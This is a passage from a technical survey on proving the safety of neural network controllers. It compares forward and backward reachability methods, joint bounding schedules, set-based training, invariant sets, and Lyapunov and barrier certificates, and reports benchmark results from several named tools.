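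The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of steps. With m 0–1 variables per step, the worst-case search in a mixed-integer program for n steps is proportional to 2^(nm). *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which describes the mixed-integer tool OvertPoly, names scalability as the key challenge of the symbolic approach. Linear bounds require less computation, but still a lot. In the robot example of Rober and How, computing every set jointly from the start exhausted memory after 40 of the 52 steps.

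A joint bound over more steps is not always tighter. Sidrane and Tumova point out that one over fewer steps can be tighter if it starts from a tighter set.

### Choosing when to bound jointly

Tools therefore compute joint bounds occasionally, with quickly computed one-step sets in between. For the earlier tool OVERT, developers tuned the schedule by hand for each problem. Sidrane and Tumova's algorithm chooses the schedule itself, within a time limit set by the user. It bounds one step from the initial set, then two steps jointly, then three, and continues for as long as the estimated time allows. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of about the longest length it has reached. The early sets are thus the tightest, which limits the errors that later steps can magnify.

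| Car model, first controller | Volume ratio to samples | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 |
| Hand-tuned schedule | 4.90 | 400 |
| Automatic schedule | 3.89 | 117 |

Across four problems, the automatic schedule took 20% to 70% less time than the hand-tuned one for a similar error. The time estimates assume that a joint bound over twice as many steps takes twice as long to compute. That assumption can be badly wrong, so the algorithm sometimes exceeds its time budget, and a larger budget does not always give tighter sets.

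Rober and How's method, CARV, also uses the unsafe set. It computes one-step sets until one of them touches the unsafe set, then recomputes that set jointly from an earlier one. If the recomputed set still touches the unsafe set, CARV goes back to the start and builds a chain of joint bounds up to the current step, each covering at most a chosen number of steps. It leaves loose sets far from any obstacle unchanged. In the robot example, CARV used only one-step sets until step 35, when one of them touched the second obstacle.

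They compared CARV with other strategies on the robot and on a double integrator. They also enlarged the radii of the robot's obstacles from 2.2 and 1.6 until verification failed, to measure how much slack each method had.

| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Robot, 52 steps | Largest increase in radius verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform splitting | 20.8 s | 540 s | 0.11 |
| Every set jointly from the start | 29.4 s | out of memory | not tested |
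| Joint bounds at fixed intervals | 1.8 s, not verified | 9.7 s, not verified | below 0.002 |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s | 0.20 |

Computing joint bounds at fixed intervals verified the original robot problem only when the interval was 8 steps, the setting used for the last column. Intervals of 6 and 7 steps were too short to suppress the wrapping effect, and every longer interval tested also failed, probably because the one-step sets in between had more time to grow. CARV succeeded for every tested limit from 8 to 24 steps. With a limit of 24, it verified an increase in radius of 0.29, and no method that uses boxes could exceed 0.33, so little avoidable error remained. The comparison covers only two systems, and the splitting method used the same grid for all obstacle sizes because a finer one would not have fit in memory.

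### CLIPPER

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues combined joint bounds with branch and bound for nonlinear plants. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, builds one computation graph of the plant and the network over the whole horizon.

For each nonlinear term of the plant, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, CLIPPER starts from a grid of points with a lower and an upper value at each. Interpolating between these values gives two surfaces that enclose the term. CROWN-style bounds need a single affine function on each side, so CLIPPER picks a slope for the lower function and raises the function until it first touches one of the lower values. The lower surface is affine between grid points, so an affine function that doesn't exceed the lower values at those points doesn't exceed the surface anywhere. Any slope gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can tune it, as with the slopes for a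 ReLU.

If the bounds fail to prove the requirement, CLIPPER splits the problem by either fixing an undecided neuron or cutting the range of a state variable at any step of the horizon. It computes how strongly the final bound depends on each candidate and chooses the one with the largest effect. Like CARV, it computes one-step boxes by default and uses joint bounds where the safety check fails.

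Splitting the state set partway through the horizon tightens the computed sets more than splitting only the initial set. With 96 pieces in both cases, the final sets were 1.4 times smaller in volume for a unicycle model and 1.7 times smaller for a rigid body whose orientation the network controls. The computation took 15% to 25% longer.

The main test used 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The requirements seem to hold in eight of them. In the other four, simulated trajectories violate the requirement, so a tool could only compute the reachable sets.

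| Tool | Requirements proved, of 8 | Sets computed, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 |

Akinwande and colleagues count both columns together, which gives CLIPPER 10 problems and CORA 8. If only proofs are counted, CLIPPER leads CORA by one problem. CLIPPER improves much more on OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, the mixed-integer tools it builds on. Both require ReLU controllers and supported only four of the problems, and CLIPPER was 3.5 to about 1,400 times as fast on those.

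CORA gave the smallest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. CORA was also faster on the unicycle (13 seconds versus 79) and on both versions of a navigation problem. In these systems the set rotates as the vehicle changes heading, and Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect there affects CLIPPER's boxes but not CORA's zonotopes. CLIPPER proved the requirement for the rigid body, which has six state variables, in 3.5 seconds, whereas CORA reached no conclusion.

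All tools analysed plants discretised with the forward Euler method, so the proofs do not cover the original continuous systems. CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach normally compete on the continuous versions, and CROWN-Reach needed changes to its source code for this test.

CLIPPER never fixed a neuron on any of the 12 problems. Most of the error that affected the bounds came from the plant, and on the unicycle only 7 of the 500 neurons were undecided in the first pass. The plant's share of the error was large partly because CLIPPER uses a fast but coarse plant enclosure. Two alternatives gave sets 3.3 times smaller for the unicycle after 15 steps, but took seven times as long. Still, the result suggests that for small controllers, refining the plant or the state helps more than refining neurons.

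Fixing neurons should matter more in larger networks. Akinwande and colleagues also analysed an emergency braking system that uses camera images, with a linear plant and a convolutional network. An earlier study had left 3,868 of 10,000 groups of starting states undecided. They settled 1,116 of these with CLIPPER and an elementary argument about braking distance. They expect the remaining 2,752 to require fixing neurons, but the selection rule did not lead to fixing any in this system either.

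### Training a network that is easier to verify

The remedies so far apply to a controller that is already trained. Set-based training instead trains the network to have small output sets. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) developed the method for networks on their own, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended it to controllers.

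At each training step, the method surrounds the current state with a small box and passes the box through the network as a zonotope. The resulting set encloses every control that the network could output for a state in the box. Training moves the centre of this set towards controls with a higher expected reward and reduces the logarithm of the set's width. The width is twice the sum of the absolute values of the generators, so it is easy to compute how it changes with each weight.

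A narrow control set does not always give a narrow set of next states. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) with controller u = −kx, the control set is narrowest at k = 0, where the controller applies no input and the state grows, but the set of next states is narrowest at k = 1.1. Penalising the width of the control set during training therefore favours weak control, and the reward has to counteract this. In the experiments of Wendl and colleagues, penalising only this width produced more cautious controllers, one of which brought a drone to its target altitude more slowly than a controller from standard training. A variant that also penalises uncertainty in the estimated reward lessened this effect for small disturbances.

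The tests used networks with two hidden ReLU layers of 64 and 32 neurons and a tanh output. With set-based training, controllers could be verified for sensor errors up to 9 times as large as with standard training. On a navigation task, set-based training cut CORA's verification time from 423 seconds to 2, and four tools verified the resulting controller, compared with two for the standard one. Verification time also fell from 130 seconds to 21 for one of the four, CROWN-Reach, which uses linear bounds and Taylor models instead of zonotopes, so the benefit is not limited to tools that use the same kind of set as the training.

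Training on the worst individual inputs that an attack could find helped against that attack, but it did not improve the proved worst-case performance over standard training.

The simpler variant of set-based training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, and the variant that also passes sets through the reward estimate took 4 to 5 times as long. Neither variant guarantees a safe controller, so the controller still has to be verified after training.

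For larger networks, the enclosures remain loose even after such training. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applied the method to robot controllers that use camera images and compared the width of the computed control set with the largest change an attack could cause within the same input set. The median ratio of width to change was 16 with set-based training and over 500 with the three other training methods.

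## What is gained by working backwards from the unsafe set?

Forward analysis starts with the initial set and computes where its states can go. Backward analysis starts with the unsafe set and computes which states lead into it. The *backward reachable set* P(k) contains every state from which the closed loop is in the unsafe set exactly k steps later:

P(0) = the unsafe set, P(k) = all states x with g(x) in P(k−1)

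The system is safe over a horizon of N steps exactly when the initial set shares no state with P(0), P(1), …, P(N).

In the running example, the closed-loop map halves positive states and keeps negative states negative. A state can therefore enter the unsafe set x ≥ 1.5 in one step only if it is at least 3, in two steps only if it is at least 6, and in three steps only if it is at least 12. These sets of starting states move away from the initial set [0.9, 1.1], so the system is safe.

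The calculation could have stopped after the first step. Since P(1), the states x ≥ 3, lies inside the unsafe set, no state outside the unsafe set can ever enter it. One backward step thus proves safety for all future time, from every start below 1.5. (The states below 1.5 form an invariant set.)

### Why one cannot run the network in reverse

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why passing the unsafe set backwards through the network, layer by layer, fails. A ReLU outputs zero for every z ≤ 0, so reversing it can produce an infinitely large set. Many weight matrices also have no inverse. For instance, a layer with two inputs and one output sends a whole line of inputs to the same value.

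Within one linear region, the states that lead into a polytope are exactly those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which can be written down even if the map on that region has no inverse. But a backward analysis has to consider every region where a predecessor might lie, while a forward analysis needs only the regions that its current set touches.

Most methods therefore approximate the backward set. A safety proof needs an outer approximation, because if the computed set missed a state that leads to a collision, the verifier could certify an initial set containing that state. A guarantee of reaching a goal needs an inner approximation, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal. Everett and colleagues' formula for running their linear method one step backwards gives inner sets, so it cannot prove safety.

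### The method of Rober and colleagues

CROWN can bound a network only on a known set of inputs, and in backward analysis that set is what one is looking for. Rober and colleagues get around this by first ignoring the network. For a linear plant, one step works as follows:

1. Find all states from which some control within the actuator limits leads to the target set. Minimising and maximising each state variable, with one linear program each, gives a box around them.
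2. Bound the network on this box by two affine functions, using CROWN.
3. Minimise and maximise each state variable again, now allowing only controls between the two functions. The resulting box is an outer approximation of P(1).

Suppose the running example permits states in [−5, 5] and controls in [−3, 2]. With the strongest upward control, the next state is 1.1x + 2, which reaches 1.5 if x is at least −0.45. The first step therefore gives [−0.45, 5]. On this interval, CROWN's upper bound is u ≤ 0.167 − 0.633x, so the next state is at most 0.467x + 0.167. This bound reaches 1.5 only for x ≥ 2.86, close to the exact limit of 3.

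CROWN's lower bound, u ≥ −0.25 − 0.55x, yields an inner approximation. The next state is at least 0.55x − 0.25, so every state from 3.18 upwards certainly enters the unsafe set. The relaxation is too loose to establish whether states between 2.86 and 3.18 do.

For P(2) and beyond, each linear program includes the constraints of all remaining steps up to the target, which limits the wrapping effect.

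In one test by Rober and colleagues, backward analysis proved safety where the forward method Reach-LP failed. A network steers a robot around a square obstacle. The robot passes above the obstacle if it starts in the upper part of the initial set, and below it if it starts in the lower part. Reach-LP took 0.5 seconds but could not certify safety, because a convex set that contains both branches also covers the space between them, where the obstacle is. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and never touched the initial set, which proved safety in 2.0 seconds. Splitting the initial set along the line between the upper and lower starting points would also help, but that line depends on the trained network, and the researchers expect it to be hard to find.

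Backward sets computed with mixed-integer programs revealed a design flaw in a nonlinear version of the robot. Its network outputs a speed and a heading between 0 and 2π, where both ends of the range mean "right". The heading should be near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Because the network's output is continuous, somewhere in between it equals π, which means "left", and a robot to the right of the obstacle then drives into it. The researchers traced the cause after seeing that the backward sets stretched out to the right. The safety proof over nine steps still held because the initial set lay on the left. Measuring the heading from −π to π would have moved the flaw to the left and made the system unsafe.

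### Splitting backward sets

The box from the first step can be much larger than the true backward set, and CROWN's bounds are loose on large boxes. Rober and colleagues therefore split the box, using random samples to find the pieces that matter. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, a uniform grid needed 5⁶ = 15,625 pieces and 3,796 seconds to prove that the quadrotor avoids an obstacle. Solving the linear programs more efficiently reduced the time to 1,365 seconds, and using the samples to guide the splitting, with at most 750 pieces, reduced it to 28 seconds.

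Further splitting of this kind eventually stops helping. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) attributes this limit to the steps nearer the target. When the method computes P(2), trajectories have to pass through the box around P(1), and the network's bounds must hold on that whole box. Splitting the candidates for P(2) more finely does not tighten those bounds.

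One remedy is to split the target set as well. Each piece of the target has smaller backward sets at every step, so all the bounds tighten. Splitting only the target did worst in tests, because even a tiny target can have a large box of candidate predecessors. Combining the two kinds of splitting cut the error nearly tenfold for the same computing time. The tests covered only a double integrator over five steps, controlled by a network of ten neurons.

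### Exact backward sets with hybrid zonotopes

The hybrid zonotope that stores every pair (x, π(x)) of a ReLU network can be used for both forward and backward reachability. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) keep the pairs (x, u) for which Ax + Bu lies in the target and then drop u, which gives the exact backward set for a linear plant. As in the forward direction, the set's description grows linearly. One mixed-integer program per step checks whether the backward set overlaps the initial set, and it raises no false alarms because the backward set is exact.

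For a double integrator controlled by a network with 15 hidden neurons, computing five backward sets took 0.007 seconds and solving the mixed-integer programs took 0.56 seconds. The system was safe, but two early algorithms by Rober, Everett and How had raised a false alarm. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used hybrid zonotopes to compute 50 backward sets of a pendulum model in 0.9 seconds, while the exact method of Vincent and Schwager took 70 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors hybrid zonotopes, because the older method's time includes listing the polytopes one by one, while a hybrid zonotope defers this search until the set is queried.

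*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear plants and other activation functions, but yields only outer approximations. The 2026 extension by Zhang and Xu covers recurrent networks, which carry hidden values from one step to the next. Because the next state then depends on these values as well as the current state, one cannot apply the same one-step set repeatedly. Zhang and Xu build, for each step t, the set of all pairs of a first state and the state at step t. Restricting the first state to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the second to the unsafe set gives the backward reachable set.

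### How backward analysis found the ACAS Xu collisions

Backward analysis also revealed the collisions in the early ACAS Xu prototype. Bak and Tran changed the controller slightly by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, which can be found by running a network once per cell. The method does not invert or relax the networks, so it works for networks of any size and type.

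It starts from the collision states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude. A coarse grid cuts these into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece and each advisory, the method does the following:

1. Compute the states one second earlier from which this advisory leads into the piece. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the calculation is exact.
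2. Keep only the grid cells in which the networks really issue this advisory.
3. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the piece is safe. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the method has found a complete path to a collision.

The path may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks. They refine the grid and try again if the aircraft miss each other in the replay.

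Several of the confirmed collisions involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, but others do not. In one, the aircraft flies at 964 feet per second, whereas it never exceeded 343 in the collisions found by 150 million random simulations with converging altitudes. In another, which occurs after 159 seconds of flight, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input causes the collision.

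The same method can prove safety. For aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proves safety only for the controller with rounding, not for the original networks.

An earlier forward analysis of a simpler variant, with smaller networks and fixed speeds, took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the larger networks safe, with rounding, in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. But the forward method can account for sensor errors and pilot delay, while Bak and Tran's method assumes there are none.

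### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

A verifier can also work from both ends. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) divides the horizon into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. The verifier proves that the system avoids the unsafe set by showing that no forward set touches it and that the last forward set touches none of the outer backward sets. It proves that the system reaches its goal by showing that the last forward set lies inside an inner backward set of the goal.

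To compute the outer sets, FABRIC encloses the nonlinear plant between piecewise-linear bounds and solves mixed-integer programs. It requires no limits on the control. It starts with the full set of permitted states, computes a box around the predecessors, and repeats the calculation with that box as the permitted set. In the running example, the first pass gave x ≥ 2.86. A second pass on [2.86, 5], where no neuron is undecided, gives the exact limit of 3.

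To compute the inner sets, FABRIC samples states from the outer set, tests which reach the target, and fits a box inside the region of successful samples. A forward analysis must then confirm that every state in the box reaches the target.

Akinwande and colleagues compared their outer sets with those of the 2022 mixed-integer method by Rober and colleagues, over five backward steps. The new sets had over 40 times less volume for a unicycle model and over 2,900 times less for a rigid body with six state variables, and they took less time to compute. The older method often hit its time limit on these problems, which loosened its bounds, so the ratios depend partly on that limit.

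The next table gives times in seconds for complete proofs, each as a range over three network sizes.

| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 20 steps | 2–3 | 10–17 | 6–9 |
| Unicycle, 50 steps | 1,158–2,928 | 261–385 | 260–409 |
| Rigid body, 10 steps | 5,823–7,223 | 7,350–10,659 | 3,459–4,182 |

A single forward run checks both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. With the times of its two runs added together, FABRIC is 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than the forward-only run on the unicycle, about half as fast on the rigid body, and about eight times slower on TORA. On the unicycle, FABRIC ran only 3 of the 50 steps backwards and completed the other 47 in less than 400 seconds, so the forward-only run must have spent most of its time on the last few steps or on a slower way of grouping the steps.

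### When forward analysis is the better choice

Backward analysis is most useful when the unsafe set is small and the initial set is large, or when trajectories split around an obstacle. It also helps when nobody knows the starting state in advance. A vehicle can store the backward sets and compare its current state with them, as Rober and colleagues suggest.

Forward analysis is usually the better choice when the initial set is small and known, because the network's input states are known from the outset and each step takes less computation than a backward step. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use backward analysis for at most a quarter of the horizon. The difference in computation is even larger for goals, because every inner set needs its own forward checks.

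Stability also favours the forward direction, because a good controller draws trajectories together. Sets therefore shrink when followed forwards and grow when followed backwards. If the unsafe set in the running example were [1.5, 2], its predecessors would be [3, 4], then [6, 8], then [12, 16]. On positive states, any error in a computed set halves with each forward step and doubles with each backward step.

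## Can safety be proved for all future time?

A proof over N steps doesn't cover step N+1, but a cruise controller can run indefinitely. A proof for all time can use an *invariant set*, which is a set S of states that the closed loop never leaves. In discrete time, this means that g(x) lies in S for every x in S. If S also contains the initial set and no unsafe state, the system is safe forever. This follows by induction, because the state starts in S, and if it is in S at one step, it is in S at the next.

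In the running example, the closed-loop map multiplies positive states by 0.5 and negative states by 0.7, so it sends S = [−1.1, 1.1] to [−0.77, 0.55], which lies inside S. Since S contains the initial set [0.9, 1.1] and no state at or above 1.5, this one step of analysis proves safety for all time.

An outer approximation of g(S) is enough for the proof if it fits inside S. Interval bounds put the control in [−0.66, 0.44] and 1.1x in [−1.21, 1.21]. They fail here because the resulting range for the next state, [−1.87, 1.65], does not fit inside S. A linear relaxation gives [−1.21 + 0.44α₂, 1.21 − 0.66α₁], where α₁ and α₂ are the slopes of the lower lines. This range fits inside S if α₁ is at least 1/6 and α₂ is at least 1/4, so even a fairly loose relaxation works. The relaxation's errors cannot build up over time because the proof has only one step.

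A disturbance of at most w_max widens the image to [−0.77 − w_max, 0.55 + w_max], so S remains invariant up to w_max = 0.33. Control theorists call such a set *robustly invariant*.

Finding S is the hard part. The initial set rarely works, and the right shape depends on the system. For example, the earlier loop turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20% at each step. A box with half-widths a and b has an image with half-width 0.57(a + b) in both directions. This is more than the smaller of a and b, so no box is invariant, although every disc around the origin is.

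An invariant set can also extend a finite-horizon proof. If every trajectory stays safe up to step N and is then inside a safe invariant set, it stays safe forever.

### Bounding the signals under a lasting perturbation

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, apply the induction to the signals in the loop. Their plant is linear, and an adversary may disturb the sensor reading or the state by a bounded amount at every step, forever. They look for a limit ȳ on the reading and a limit ū on the control that satisfy two conditions:

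- Whenever the reading is at most ȳ in size, the network's output is at most ū in size. A network verifier such as CROWN can prove this.
- Controls of at most ū and perturbations of at most w_max, applied at every step, never push the reading above ȳ.

The second condition uses the sum s, over all later steps, of the absolute values of the plant's response to a single unit push. Controls of magnitude at most ū can contribute at most s·ū to the response. If the system starts at zero, both limits hold at every step, because each holds as long as the other has held so far.

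The sum s is finite only if the plant is stable. For an unstable plant, Wang and colleagues split the network into a linear part and a remainder, π(y) = K₀y + π₀(y), and count the linear part as part of the plant. In the running example, K₀ = −0.5 leaves the remainder −0.1|x|, and the plant becomes

x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) − 0.1|x(t)| + w(t)

A unit push now produces the responses 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, which add up to 2.5. The second condition is 2.5(0.1ȳ + w_max) ≤ ȳ, and the smallest limit that satisfies it is ȳ = w_max/0.3, or about 0.033 for w_max = 0.01. No smaller limit would hold, because a constant disturbance of −0.01 brings the state arbitrarily close to −0.033.

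To find ȳ, the algorithm starts from zero, bounds the network, computes the resulting limit on the reading, and repeats with a slightly larger value. In the example, the limits are 0.025, 0.031 and 0.033. The search succeeds if the limit stops growing and fails if it exceeds the maximum the user allows.

This approach needs no Lipschitz constant, so it also covers controllers whose output jumps, for instance because of rounding. Wang and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever a standard Lipschitz-based argument does. On a linearised model of a cart balancing a pole, with 16 ReLU neurons per hidden layer, it certified sensor errors 5.3 times as large as the Lipschitz-based argument did, though these were still tiny, about 0.07 degrees.

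In the same experiment, random simulation greatly underestimated how far the pole could deviate. With random sensor errors, the largest deviation in a million steps was 5.2 units. Errors of the same size, timed to excite the loop's resonance, produced a deviation of 31.4 units.

### Mixed-integer programs

If S is a polytope, its invariance can be checked exactly. For each face vᵀx ≤ d, a mixed-integer program maximises vᵀx(t+1) over all states in S and all allowed disturbances. S is robustly invariant exactly when no maximum exceeds the corresponding d. To perform this check, Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2025), in *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems*, extend their encoding of the plant and network to include bounded disturbances. Unlike some earlier methods, theirs needs no stabilising reference controller. It can also handle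 a nonlinear plant by approximating it as piecewise affine and treating the approximation error as a disturbance whose bounds differ from piece to piece.

Some methods build invariant sets from outer approximations of the states reachable in k steps. Looking several steps ahead helps when trajectories can leave a candidate set S but later return. If every trajectory from S is back in S after k steps, then S together with all the states reached in between is invariant. For example, after two steps the shrinking square has turned by 90 degrees and is 64% as wide, so it lies inside the original square. To prove safety, the set reached after one step must also contain no unsafe states.

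Teichrib and Schulze Darup look for large invariant sets, in which the system can operate safely, and for small ones to which it converges. In the running example with w_max = 0.01, the smallest invariant interval is [−0.033, 0.02].

### Boxes and bent boxes

For a controller that acts continuously, the embedding system that immrax uses can also prove that a box is invariant. In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) show that a box is invariant if one evaluation of the embedding system establishes that no state variable is increasing on its upper face or decreasing on its lower face. If the check succeeds, a single trajectory of the embedding system yields a family of nested invariant boxes, and the states converge to the final box.

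Boxes can fail to be invariant even for ordinary plants. If the state is a position p and a velocity v, some states on the box's upper face in p have positive velocity and so leave the box. A slanted box can still be invariant. If the controller makes dv/dt = −2p − 3v, then 2p + v and p + v both decay exponentially, so the parallelogram |2p + v| ≤ 1, |p + v| ≤ 1 is invariant. Harapanahalli and colleagues find such sets by a linear change of coordinates and demonstrate the method on a leader-follower system with eight state variables.

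A nonlinear change of coordinates can bend the box as well. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (October 2026) use an invertible neural network to make this change. They fix a box in the new coordinates and train the network until the box appears invariant. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that one sampling step maps the box into itself. The controller stays unchanged, which is necessary when a regulator receives a finished product.

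The method found a proved invariant set for all 45 test systems, while the baseline found none. This comparison is weak because Song and colleagues adapted the baseline from a method that trains the controller along with its certificate. An invariant set proves safety only for trajectories that start inside it, so its size and position also matter.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V acts like an energy that the closed loop keeps losing. On a region X around the origin, it must satisfy

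- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in X except the origin

In the running example, V(x) = |x| works. These conditions do not make X invariant. For the loop that turns and shrinks the state, V(x) = x₁² + x₂² falls by 36% at every step, yet the corner (1, 1) of the square moves to (0, 1.13), outside the square. A *sublevel set*, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c, is invariant if it fits inside X. In this example, the sublevel sets that fit are discs of radius up to 1.

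Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, search for V of the form xᵀPx. For a fixed state x, the decrease condition is a linear inequality on the entries of P. Their algorithm alternates between two tasks:

1. Choose a matrix P that satisfies the inequalities for a finite sample of states.
2. Use a mixed-integer program to look for a state in X where V fails to decrease. If there is one, add it to the sample and return to step 1.

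Each new state rules out some of the remaining matrices. The algorithm chooses P near the centre of those that remain, which guarantees that it will finish if the valid matrices fill a region of non-zero volume. The same search works for piecewise quadratic functions, which can succeed where no single P does.

For nonlinear plants, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller and V together. They cut X into cells, bound the plant on each cell with α,β-CROWN, and check the decrease with one mixed-integer program per cell. To choose c, they take a larger region that contains every next state from X and find the smallest value of V in the part outside X. If c is below that value, a state in X with V(x) ≤ c cannot jump out of X, because V would have to rise. (Their proposition does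 not restrict the sublevel set to X, which matters if V is small again further out. Their algorithm does.)

They compared several kinds of V on two plants with two state variables each:

| Average certified area | Pendulum | Path tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with quadratic upper and lower bounds | 821 | 24 |
| Quadratic function xᵀPx | 324 | 56 |

A more flexible V therefore does not reliably certify more. Training and verification together took one to six minutes on average. The pendulum is an easy case because its motor can produce eight times the maximum gravitational torque.

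Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the origin unchecked, because the decrease there is too close to zero for the solver. Their proof therefore does not establish convergence to the origin, but for safety it is enough that no state in the neighbourhood jumps out of the sublevel set. *Hyperlyve* (2026) aims at exact proofs of convergence in continuous time, but it assumes a closed loop without kinks, which rules out most ReLU controllers.

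Disturbances can keep a system from converging to a single point. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) therefore start from a known robustly invariant set and look for the states from which the system safely converges to it under every allowed disturbance. They train a network to describe these states and certify the result with α,β-CROWN or dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities.

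### Barrier functions

Safety does not require convergence at all. A *barrier function* h only separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones:

- h(x) ≥ 0 on the initial set
- h(x) < 0 on the unsafe set
- h(g(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0

The states with h(x) ≥ 0 then form a safe invariant set. In the running example, h(x) = 1.4 − x works, because every state up to 1.4 moves to a state of at most 0.7.

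In continuous time, the third condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Inside the set, h may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate of decrease shrinks as h approaches zero, and on the boundary h cannot decrease at all.

If h is itself a ReLU network, it has no derivative at its kinks. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) uses generalised derivatives there, and proves that under mild conditions α needs only two slopes, one for positive values and one for negative. Another approach avoids derivatives, but *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports that most of the computation in an earlier version went into listing the combinations of linear regions that meet along the boundary.

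### VerSAILLE: checking the network against a proved envelope

Control theory already has safety proofs for many plants. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses them in a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that defines which control inputs are allowed in each state without choosing among them. A proof that doesn't involve the network shows that a system obeying the envelope stays in a known invariant set and is safe. The remaining step is to check that the network's output is an allowed input in every state of this set. If it is, the system controlled by the network is also safe for all time.

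In the running example, the invariant set could be |x| ≤ 1.4 with the envelope

−1.4 − 1.1x ≤ u ≤ 1.4 − 1.1x

Any allowed input keeps the next state within 1.4 of zero. The network passes, because 1.1x + π(x) lies between −0.98 and 0.7.

The detour has no benefit for such a simple plant, but it helps when the plant obeys a differential equation, because no single tool then has to enclose the plant's motion and the network together. The envelope proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, a formal logic for programs that contain differential equations. The proof also covers the time between control decisions.

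But the condition on the network becomes harder to check, because it can be nonlinear and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. For example, a car that closes in on another at relative speed v and can brake at rate B needs a gap of more than v²/(2B). Teuber and colleagues therefore add an algorithm called Mosaic, which encloses the nonlinear terms in piecewise-linear bounds and passes the resulting linear queries to the verifier nnenum. When nnenum finds a possible violation, Mosaic checks the original condition exactly on the surrounding region where the network is affine. Looser bounds therefore slow verification but cause no false alarms.

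The main test used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. With 270 ReLUs each, in six hidden layers of 45 neurons, they are the largest networks the method has verified. In the test, the intruding aircraft flies level. Expanding the condition directly could have produced 39 trillion separate questions, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
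| "Do not climb" or "do not descend" | safe | about 20 minutes each |
| Six advisories to climb or descend | unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 violating regions each | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network reverses an advisory to climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The safe results do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and Teuber and colleagues found violations even in the two cases found safe when the intruder was not flying level. A violation doesn't prove that a collision will happen, because an envelope may also forbid harmless inputs.

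Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, divide the work in a similar way for a network that doses an antibiotic. In their model, a dose D raises the concentration in the blood by at most κD, where κ depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. Each dose peaks before the next one, so the contributions of older doses can only fall. The concentration c therefore never exceeds the limit C if

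κ π(c) ≤ C − c for every c up to C

This condition is linear, so the network verifier Marabou can check it. The proof assistant Rocq checks the induction over doses and the nonlinear pharmacology. (κ contains exponentials, which must be rounded so that κ is never too small. The paper's text swaps the two cases for the rounding direction.) The patient model is deliberately simple and the training data are synthetic. A controller that never gave a dose would also pass, so the proof rules out overdoses but does not show that the treatment works.

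### The largest set that any controller could keep safe

Sometimes no invariant set exists because the actuators are too weak. In a *controlled invariant set*, every state has at least one permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. The largest such set contains every invariant set that a controller with the same input limits could achieve.

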